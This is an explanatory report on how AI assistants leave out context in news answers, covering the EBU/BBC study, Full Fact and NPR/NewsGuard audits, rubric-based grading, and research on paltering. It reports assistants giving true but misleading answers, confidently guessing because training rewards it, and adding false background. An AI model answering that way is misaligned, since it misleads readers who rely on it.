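# Training AI assistants to give readers the context they need on breaking and disputed news

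## What does it mean for a news summary to lack context?

A news summary lacks context when it leaves out something readers need to understand the event correctly, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Editors have long dealt with this problem in short news items. AI developers now face it too, because assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions about the news in their own words, usually after searching the web.

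In 2025, the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT, "Is climate change getting better?" ChatGPT wrote that of "219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024", climate change had intensified 25. VRT was taking part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries grade such answers. The VRT journalist found that ChatGPT had left out a number from the article it cited. Climate scientists had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 of them, and they found that climate change had made 25 of those 29 worse.

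The two ways of stating the result give very different shares:

- 25 ÷ 219 ≈ 11%
- 25 ÷ 29 ≈ 86%

Someone who reads only the answer will conclude that climate change plays a part in about one disaster in nine. But that share includes 190 disasters that nobody examined, as if scientists had ruled out climate change in all of them. Among the disasters that were examined, the share was about six in seven.

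Both numbers in the answer match the cited article. Only the word "analyzed" is open to objection, because the scientists screened all 219 events against a set of thresholds (a flood qualifies if, for example, it kills more than 100 people) but studied only 29 in depth. Without that word, nothing in the sentence would be false, but it would be just as misleading.

The scientists' own account, World Weather Attribution's *When Risks Become Reality* (2024), gives 26 events, not 25, as does Euronews (2024), which moves the shares to 12% and 90%. The group chose its 29 cases partly for the data available and partly to cover a range of regions and hazards, so they are not a random sample and 86% is not an estimate for the full 219 either. Heatwaves made up 79 of the 219 events but only 5 of the 29 studied, and World Weather Attribution holds that climate change has made "virtually every heatwave"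 hotter and more likely. If that is right, heatwaves alone would bring the share to roughly a third of all 219, three times what ChatGPT's sentence implies. A studied case outside the 26 was also not necessarily found to be unaffected by climate change. The study of floods in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iran, for example, was inconclusive because the climate models performed poorly.

These details do not all matter equally. A *material omission* leaves out something that would change what a reasonable reader believes about the event. Leaving out the 29 is material. Giving 25 instead of the scientists' 26 is a discrepancy, but it would not change a reasonable reader's view of the climate. *Contextual adequacy* is how fully a summary gives a non-expert the context needed to avoid being misled on the question asked. It depends on the question as well as the text, so the same sentence would do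 little harm if the reader had asked how many disasters the group had recorded.

### Background, caveats and competing accounts

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the study, distinguishes answers that omit a significant detail from answers that omit a significant viewpoint. Details can usefully be split into two kinds, which makes three kinds of context in all.

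*Background* means the earlier facts a reader needs to make sense of a new one. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Microsoft's Copilot what was happening with the recovery of the Bayesian, a sunken superyacht, the answer left out a diver's death almost a month earlier, which had seriously delayed the work.

A *caveat* states the limits of a claim, such as its scope, source, date or uncertainty. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, several assistants repeated a US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this estimate came from a forecasting model, which gave that range a 35% probability. The missing 29 in the climate answer is also a caveat, because it limits the claim's scope.

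A *competing account* is a rival version of what happened that an identifiable party holds or that evidence supports. Copilot told Radio-Canada that new US tariffs were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted.

A caveat often takes a few words attached to the claim it limits. Background may take a sentence or two of history. A competing account is harder to handle because the writer has to decide how much space and credence to give it, and someone will usually object to the decision.

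An event is *breaking* while reporters and officials are still establishing its basic facts, and *contested* when people dispute its facts, causes or meaning, however long ago it happened. The death toll in Myanmar was breaking news for some weeks but not very contested. Elon Musk's raised arm at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 was contested but only briefly breaking, because video showed what he did within minutes, while people argued for months over whether it was a Nazi salute. Trump's tariffs in the spring of 2025 were both, since the rates kept changing while governments and economists argued over their purpose. The number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup is neither. Breaking events mostly call for caveats about what nobody knows yet, while contested events more often call for competing accounts.

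### From question to answer

An assistant that searches the web takes roughly four steps to answer a news question and can lose context at any of them.

1. **Query.** The assistant turns the user's words into one or more searches. The language of the question, the user's location and any assumption in the wording all affect what it looks for.
2. **Retrieval.** A search system finds documents and puts them before the model that will write the answer.
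3. **Selection.** The model draws on some passages from those documents and ignores the rest.
4. **Writing.** The model condenses what it has selected into a few sentences.

The wording and language of a question may narrow the context in the answer. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answer was yes, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When VRT asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, the answer was that the main target was the European Union. Each answer focused on the audience's own region and missed the wider conflict. The question may not be the only cause, since the broadcasters used different assistants and each told its assistant to prefer the broadcaster's own reporting.

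If the retrieved documents lack context, the later steps can't draw it from them. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini based its answer on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. None of them mentioned the two constitutional changes that had made such a long tenure possible, so the model could have supplied that background only from its training. Old documents cause similar problems. Relying on an article from 2006, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford".

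In the climate example, the cited article contained the number 29, so the loss happened after retrieval. Czech Radio found a similar loss when Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but reported only one of the two opposing views.

An assistant can also include a relevant fact but describe it misleadingly. Perplexity gave Rai the Geological Survey's estimate for Myanmar and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". That was the wrong caveat because it let readers mistake a forecast for a provisional count of the dead. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants also often combined articles from different dates into a single narrative, so readers could not tell which facts had replaced earlier ones.

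Outsiders see the question, the links and the answer, but not the searches or the passages the model didn't use. They can sometimes show that retrieval succeeded, as VRT did, but they can seldom tell whether the model failed when selecting passages or when writing the answer, and in many systems it does both at once.

### Some terms from training

Developers can improve the search system, change the model's standing instructions, or train the model itself. Later sections use a few terms for training methods.

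A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as news questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to work out a score. A *model judge* is a language model that does the grading. Developers use model judges largely because reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many answers, and journalists in the EBU study found that checking a single answer could take several hours.

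Suppose a rubric for the climate question gives two points for the correct number of intensified events, three for stating that scientists studied only 29 events, and one for adding that the 29 were not a random sample. If the cited article's figure of 25 is correct, ChatGPT's sentence earns two of the six points. A version that also says only 29 events were studied earns five. If the rubric had only the first criterion, both versions would get full marks, and training on those marks would not make the model mention the 29 more often.

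Something similar may already have happened with uncertainty. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that models guess confidently because common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting they don't know. Similarly, a grading scheme that checks only whether the stated facts are right doesn't penalize omissions.

### How many people get news this way

The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of its Digital News Report 2026. In that survey, 10% of respondents said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Use is most common in the youngest age group (17%, compared with 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely.

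How these people use chatbots matters more for the question of context. Of those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 30% want the news made easier to understand. These people lack some of the context or want someone else to sort it for them. Many read only the answer. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of the users therefore do not click through regularly, and because the figures are self-reported, the real share who do may well be lower. A reader who never opened VRT's link could not have discovered the 29.

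The 10% also leaves out everyone who sees an AI summary without looking for one. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, though this covers all searches, not only those about news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week.

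Fewer people turn to AI for breaking news, at least for now. In December 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 1% of US adults turned first to a chatbot for more information when news broke. Google restricts its AI summaries on searches directly about the latest news, but shows them on searches for the surrounding context, where contested events tend to come up.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. They probably don't notice omissions as readily. Readers can catch a wrong date if it conflicts with something they already know, but nothing in the text shows them that a denominator is missing.

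### Limited space

The obvious remedy is to add the missing context, which would barely lengthen the climate answer. ChatGPT's sentence has 15 words, and few people would object to this 20-word version: "Of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, scientists studied 29 in depth and found that climate change had intensified 25."

Under the EBU's toolkit, an answer should include "all the relevant information required for the answer to be informative and not misleading", at the right level of detail. A short answer can rarely include everything relevant, so somebody has to decide what is required. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT suspected that Copilot did worst on context because its answers were the shortest. But a longer answer can still leave out necessary context if it includes the wrong information. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot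 replied that Britain had escaped the tariffs on the EU because of Brexit, and never described the calculation. Readers may also miss the important fact in a long answer.

The choice of context can also favour a side. Suppose a writer has room for one more sentence about the weather of 2024. Explaining that the 29 cases were not a random sample would make the 86% look less secure. Saying that climate change makes nearly every heatwave worse would make the 11% look absurd. The writer could also mention El Niño, the natural warming of the Pacific that made some of the year's disasters more likely. World Weather Attribution acknowledges this effect, but adds that people often overemphasised El Niño's influence and that most of its own studies found climate change played the bigger part. Mentioning El Niño without that comparison gives readers a reason to discount climate change, but a writer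 who leaves it out will look to some readers like an advocate.

All of these sentences would be true and relevant, and none would contain an opinion. An assistant can therefore slant an answer without *editorialization* (adding a value judgement in its own voice). It does so through *framing*, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an event to encourage a particular reading. Giving every side equal space doesn't solve this, because it produces *false balance* when the evidence is unequal. Many editors instead follow a rule of *due weight*, giving each account space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Someone must still judge which sources are reliable and how much support each account has. With an AI assistant, the developer has made part of that judgement in advance for every user.

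## How often do AI assistants leave out context that readers need?

The best estimate comes from an October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, which supplied most of the examples above. Journalists found a significant problem with context in 14% of the answers they checked. Developers have since replaced the models behind those answers. Audits from 2026 cover newer models, but few score missing context.

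### The broadcasters' study

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Finland's Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers and 2,760 possible answers in total (23 × 30 × 4). After the organisers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to check, 2,709 remained. Broadcasters could also add their own questions, mostly on national stories, but the headline figures exclude those.

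The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and didn't try to trick the assistants. They favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered.

The 271 journalists rated the answers without seeing the assistants' names. On each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". To rate context, they judged whether a non-expert would get enough information, and enough of the relevant perspectives, to understand the answer. An issue was significant if it materially affected the answer, which is close to the idea of a material omission. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the evidence supported every significant issue its journalists had reported.

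| Assistant | Answers | Significant context issue | Some context issue | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 157 (23%) | 245 (36%) | 37% |
| Gemini | 675 | 85 (13%) | 214 (32%) | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 68 (10%) | 199 (29%) | 36% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 66 (10%) | 181 (27%) | 30% |
| All four | 2,709 | 376 (14%) | 839 (31%) | 45% |

The last column covers all the criteria. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). When lesser issues are included, journalists found some issue with context in 45% of answers. The share of answers with a significant issue on any criterion is also 45%, but this is a coincidence.

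Copilot produced 42% of the significant context issues. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so Copilot was about as accurate as the others, and it tied with Perplexity for the fewest sourcing issues. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers but was much closer to ChatGPT than to Copilot on context. Among these four, good accuracy or sourcing did not predict how much context an assistant left out.

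For individual questions, the EBU gives only a combined rate for all significant issues except sourcing. The rate was 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% for the death toll in Myanmar and 46% for why the US bombed Yemen, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the World Cup. Rates were mostly higher for questions about breaking and contested events than for questions about settled facts, but the rate for why Trump wanted to buy Greenland was only 16%.

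### Short answers

Copilot made two of the omissions described earlier, leaving out the diver's death during the salvage of the Bayesian and one side of the radio debate about Chinese exports. Its answers were also sometimes very short. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked, "Should I worry about the bird flu?", Copilot wrote three sentences, in which it reported that outbreaks in mammals had doubled in a year, called this worrying, and suggested consulting RTBF. It didn't explain how the virus spreads or whether people could catch it, which is presumably what someone asking that question wants to know.

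Sweden's SVT suspected that Copilot did poorly on context because its answers were short, and other broadcasters' impressions fit that explanation. They described Copilot's answers as short, Gemini's as variable but often concise, and ChatGPT's and Perplexity's as longer and more detailed. ChatGPT and Perplexity also had the fewest context issues.

Four assistants are too few to settle this, however, and they differ in more than the length of their answers. Microsoft did not disclose which model Copilot was using, for example. A better test would compare short and long answers from the same assistant. The bird flu answer also suggests that space was not the only problem, because a sentence on the risk to people would have taken no more room than the one recommending RTBF.

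### Is 14% the right figure?

The raters worked for organisations with an interest in the result. Broadcasters fear that assistants will draw away their audiences, and the study's foreword calls for regulators to act and for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. When the BBC published a smaller first round in February 2025, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and checking how often human journalists make similar mistakes. The international study did neither. Without a human comparison, it's hard to say how bad 14% is, since a broadcaster's own three-sentence news brief might fail the same test fairly often.

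The raters' expertise may matter as much as their interests. They had to judge what a non-expert needed, but many of them knew the stories well. A specialist can object to an omission that would mislead nobody, or fill in a missing fact from memory without noticing that it isn't there.

Both problems affect the overall figure of 14% more than the comparison between assistants, because the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer (although Copilot's brevity may have identified it). The gap between Copilot and the others is therefore more reliable than the 14%.

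The share of answers with a significant context issue also varied between broadcasters, from 4% to 24%, although they all used the same assistants and the same questions. If the true rate had been 14% everywhere, chance alone would have put nearly all the broadcasters between about 8% and 20%, because each had only about 120 answers. The rest of the spread could come from assistants doing worse in some languages or from journalists being stricter in some newsrooms. The EBU acknowledges both possibilities but did not design the study to separate them.

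Each question also began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write and which sometimes seems to have made the answer worse. When Georgia's broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. When Radio France asked Gemini the same question, Gemini relied on one of Radio France's satirical segments, and the journalist who rated the answer wrote that it had "zero context, nothing".

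Other parts of the design probably helped the assistants. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test. The organisers also had to settle the questions well in advance, so few of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered. The true rate for breaking news could be higher than 14%.

The study also tested older models. The broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants because most people do. In mid-2025, free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the time the study came out, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users to a version of GPT-5.

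The only direct evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which took part in both rounds. Its journalists found significant context issues in 22% of answers from December 2024 and 13% of those from mid-2025, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. Gemini improved from 36% to 5%, while Copilot stayed at around 24% and Perplexity at around 14%. The BBC rated only 237 answers in the second round, so Gemini's 5% represents about three answers, and its rate in the full international sample was 13%. The second round also covered slower-moving stories, which may account for some of the improvement. Today's assistants probably leave out less than those of 2025, but these figures are too limited to estimate how much less.

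### Rules that apply in only one part of a country

A more recent British test turned up one kind of omission repeatedly. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a benchmark that the fact-checking charity runs. For ten weeks the charity put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff then rated the answers by hand on five criteria:

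- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the answer gives good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

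Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive subjects. But England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set many of their own rules, and several chatbots described one nation's rules as if they applied throughout the UK. For example, patients pay for many prescriptions in England but not in the other three nations, so an answer that gives the charge without adding "in England" would be wrong for the minority of people in the UK who live outside England.

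This is a missing caveat about scope, and it shows that whether an answer gives enough context depends on the reader as well as the question. The omission misleads someone in Glasgow but not someone in Leeds. An assistant often can't be sure where the user lives, but adding two words would make the answer work for both readers.

Full Fact also found that chatbots presented old figures or policies as current and, in a few cases, gave clearly inconsistent answers. The broadcasters could not have measured this inconsistency, because each of them put each question to each assistant only once. The same question on a different day might have produced an answer that included the missing context, or one that left out more.

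In an earlier, simpler trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims shortly before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. Its August analysis of the first five months listed 39 major errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window as real. The answers often improved after Full Fact published its fact check. All three corrected themselves about the Ryanair picture, but two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

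Full Fact does not give the total number of answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI and Google also objected that the charity had used the interface for developers, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. That was fair for two of the three, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made mistakes.

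The trial measured false statements, not omissions, but one answer shows a risk of encouraging assistants to add context. Reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added, as background, that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about the mayor's policies. This was false, and the links led to fake news articles. A grader who gives credit for background therefore also needs to check that it is true.

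### State propaganda

Chatbots did better in a test of foreign propaganda, where the context readers most need is often that the event never happened or that someone else was responsible. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed it.

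In mid-July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). NPR then asked three things about each chatbot answer:

1. Did it begin with a correct answer or a direct challenge to the false premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

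Three yeses made the answer a debunk and three noes made it a complete failure. Anything in between was "muddled".

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that roughly three in four chatbot answers debunked the false story. Only 12 of the 180 chatbot answers (7%) left it unchallenged, compared with 18 of the 120 pages of search results (15%).

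The two rates are based on different standards. A results page passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. This was lenient towards the search engines, so the chatbots' real advantage may be larger. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which could have raised the failure rate for search.

Roughly 33 answers neither debunked the claim nor failed completely, and these muddled answers are the most useful for studying context. Meta AI gave one when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the claim actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. The caveat that no official confirmation had turned up appeared only in the sixth paragraph,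 under the heading "Context & caveats".

The answer therefore contained a caveat, and a grader who only checked for one would have given it credit. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such warnings are better than nothing but doubted their value "if you have to scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach them. The caveat was also too weak, because "not yet confirmed" suggests that a magazine has a story and officials haven't commented, when there was no story.

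The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. They debunked the narratives more than half the time, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Abu-Fadel reports 62 summaries in total. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and most of its summaries were right. Bing showed one for fewer than half, and most of its summaries failed. DuckDuckGo came in between. The engines showed summaries for different questions, which may explain some of the gap between them.

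Google objected that many of the supposed failures "provided useful context and links", and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection is weak if most users read the answer without clicking the links. The second is stronger, because the test used known falsehoods that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. NPR reports that Wack and his colleagues found AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where reliable sources were scarce. So a good result on claims that fact-checkers have already addressed may not carry over to a local story that only one side has covered.

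The results also apply only to English. When asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition calling for the president's resignation, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered a similar question by citing Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Because the tests involved different chatbots, language may not fully explain the difference.

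NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* put the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims at 35% in August 2025. The 2026 figure of 7% does not by itself show rapid progress, because the two tests used different claims and different scoring. If muddled answers count as failures, the 2026 figure is about 25%.

### What the audits score

The largest audits of 2026 focused on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. About 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore seem to have failed on bias or sources alone. Some of those failures could be omissions, but the study's combined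 figure doesn't separate them. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes 151,872 answers about the US midterms and focuses on wrong or outdated information.

| Audit | Size | What the graders looked for | Separate score for missing context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 2,709 answers | Accuracy, sourcing, opinion, editorialization, context | Yes |
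| Full Fact benchmark, 2026 | 22 questions, daily for ten weeks | Five criteria, including transparency and balance | No, but several criteria can catch it |
| Full Fact trial, 2026 | 39 errors, total unknown | False statements | No |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 180 chatbot answers | Whether the answer rejected a falsehood, and how soon | Only for the correction itself |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Over 3,100 questions | Accuracy, bias, choice of sources | None reported |

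ChatGPT's sentence about 25 of 219 weather events shows why the last column matters. Most of these audits would have rated it accurate, but the broadcasters flagged it because they asked about context.

Accuracy is also easier to check. A grader can compare each claim in an answer with a source, but to find an omission the grader needs to know what the answer should have contained. Full Fact wrote benchmark answers for its 22 questions, and NewsGuard supplied a fact check for each of the 15 narratives. The broadcasters relied on their journalists' knowledge, which let them cover more subjects but probably made their ratings less consistent.

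Experts or fact-checkers judged the answers in all of these audits, so the 14% estimates how often journalists think an answer would leave a non-expert without necessary context. To find out how often readers come away with a false belief, researchers would have to show them the answers and then ask what they think happened.

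## How do true reports mislead readers, and does added context correct the mistake?

True reports mislead because readers draw conclusions from what a writer mentions and what they leave out. Psychologists have given people true but misleading statements in negotiations, news bulletins and headlines, then tested what they believed or remembered. Many people formed a false belief or remembered the facts less well. Corrections and explanatory notes helped but seldom corrected the mistake completely.

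### Why silence carries a message

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people understand more than a speaker states. He assumed that people in conversation normally try to cooperate. Listeners therefore expect a speaker to give as much information as the exchange needs, to have good grounds for it, to stay relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an interpretation that would make it cooperative. Grice used the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without stating it.

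Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, built an experiment around a good example. A company wants to buy a piece of land that is worth much more for commercial use than for housing. The owner asks whether the company plans a commercial development. It does, but its representative replies, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The owner might reason like this:

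1. I asked about the future and got an answer about the past, which doesn't literally answer my question.
2. The buyer is presumably trying to answer it, so the past must be relevant. It would be relevant if the company meant to do the same again.
3. If the company had changed its plans, the buyer would have told me, since that was what I asked about.
4. So the land is for housing.

The reply is true, but the owner draws a false conclusion from it. In the third step, the owner treats the buyer's silence about new plans as evidence that there are none.

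Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The buyer could have added "but this time we're planning offices" without making the first sentence false. ChatGPT's answer about extreme weather misleads in the same way. Readers assume 219 is the right number to compare with 25 because a cooperative writer would have told them if scientists had studied only 29 events. The 20-word version cancels that assumption by including the figure of 29.

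Readers draw conclusions from an omission only if they expect the writer to know the missing fact and to think it worth mentioning. If an answer lists the World Cup's host countries without mentioning ticket prices, readers won't conclude that the tickets are free, because they didn't expect the answer to cover prices. An assistant that has just searched the web probably raises these expectations, because it appears to have looked everything up. Grice was describing speakers who mean something by their words, and philosophers can disagree about whether a language model does, but a reader who assumes that it does will draw the same conclusion from an omission whether or not that assumption is right.

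### Deception with true statements

Rogers and colleagues call the buyer's tactic *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is failing to disclose relevant information, for example by staying silent when the other person says something wrong.

In the main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the landowner. The buyers, who secretly worked for the researchers, told the truth, paltered (misled with true statements) or lied about their plans. Afterwards the owners recorded the lowest price they would accept and what they thought the buyer would do with the land. They then learned the truth and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

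| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest acceptable price | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie. The sample was small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 92% and 8%. The experiment does not show how often true statements mislead by accident, because the researchers designed this answer to mislead.

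People who palter also tend to rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In an online version with 98 pairs of negotiators, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew about the plan, gave them 2.8. Rogers and colleagues explain that palterers judge themselves by whether their statements were true, while the other side judges them by whether the impression they gave was true. A grader who only checks each claim in an AI answer against a source applies the palterer's standard and can miss a false impression.

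The researchers told the other buyers in that experiment to answer the question directly, accurately and without lying. A fifth of them still misled with true statements, so an instruction not to lie may not be enough to prevent misleading answers, at least from people with money at stake.

Paltering seems worse when it answers a direct question. In another experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and telling the buyer only how smoothly it drove. They rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 when the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems, and 3.4 when the buyer had only said they assumed it did. People usually get news from an assistant by asking a question, which is closer to the first situation.

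Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who collected their data, three of the other four authors said she had helped collect data for only one part of this paper, a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. None of the figures above come from that survey.

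### When intent matters

A palter has to be deliberate. ChatGPT's sentence about the weather resembles one, because it uses true numbers to create a false impression, but VRT's example gives no reason to think that anything in the system aimed to mislead. (Whether training can teach a language model to palter is a separate question.)

A reader who believes that climate change worsened 11% of the disasters is equally wrong whether or not the speaker meant to mislead. Intent matters for assigning blame and for deciding whether to trust the speaker again. It also matters to a developer looking for a remedy, since a model that misleads to please its users needs different training from one that leaves out denominators when it shortens a text.

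Saying whether an error was deliberate doesn't seem to make a correction work better, either. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, compared corrections that blamed an error on deliberate deception with corrections that blamed an honest mistake. They found no evidence that either kind worked better than the other, or better than simply identifying the information as false. An assistant with room for only one sentence should therefore probably use it to say what is true, unless the user asked how the error arose.

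### False beliefs and gaps in knowledge

Some omissions only leave readers less informed, while others leave them with a false belief. Copilot's answer to LRT about Trump's tariffs doesn't explain how he calculated them, and readers will probably notice. But someone who reads that climate change intensified 25 of 219 disasters thinks they have learned the answer and has no reason to look further.

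A question with a "can't tell" option can separate misled readers from uninformed ones. Suppose a researcher asks people who have read the climate answer, "In how many of the 219 disasters did scientists look for an effect of climate change and not find one?" By the cited article's figures, the true number is at most four. A misled reader subtracts 25 from 219 and says 194, while a reader who is merely uninformed says "can't tell".

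This distinction matters when space is short. Almost any extra fact adds to what a reader believes, so a rule that an answer must include everything informative has no limit. Requiring whatever prevents a false belief about the question asked is much narrower and closer to what contextual adequacy means. Copilot's tariff answer still fails, but for the simpler reason that it doesn't answer the question.

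The same omission can affect readers differently. After reading Copilot's answer on bird flu, some would conclude that they were in danger, while others would realise that they still didn't know whether they were. Readers may also arrive with a false belief, as when someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. An answer that omits who was responsible adds no new error, but it seems to confirm the existing one.

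### Hints and accusations

A false belief is harder to correct when readers have inferred it themselves. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2016) tested this with a fictional jewellery theft. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes the first experiment, in which 357 students read 13 short bulletins about the police investigation. One version stated that the owners' son "may have taken" the jewellery box. Another only hinted at his guilt by mentioning that he was paying off gambling debts. A third mentioned him without casting suspicion on him. About half the readers of each version then saw a correction explaining that he had been away on business and could not have done it.

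After a 20-minute break, the students answered nine questions about facts in the story and nine that required inference, such as how the thief had got into a locked drawer. The correction made both groups less likely to rely on the son's supposed guilt, but it was much less effective for those who had read only the hint. The same was true in a second experiment, in which the correction also pointed to a different culprit. A third experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that people who read the hint were less inclined to believe the correction.

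Rich and Zaragoza suspect that the hint made readers build their own explanation, which gave them a richer picture of the crime that they were slower to give up. Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, tested whether hints last because the explanations they prompt come to mind more easily. People who could easily call up such explanations held on to the false belief more, but this did not account for the difference between hints and direct statements. Reynolds also studied readers who reconcile the correction with their first impression. They might decide, for example, that the son was away but had sent a friend. A correction that leaves room for such a story may fail even if readers remember and believe the correction.

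Whether hints are harder to correct than direct statements may depend on the story. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Some misinformation is more easily countered*, gave 115 people a stream of 12 updates about either a warehouse fire or a van crash. In the fire story, the hint was that the storeroom had contained paint and gas cylinders, and the direct version added that investigators suspected carelessly stored flammable liquids. The hint was again harder to correct. In the crash story, the correction worked well for both versions.

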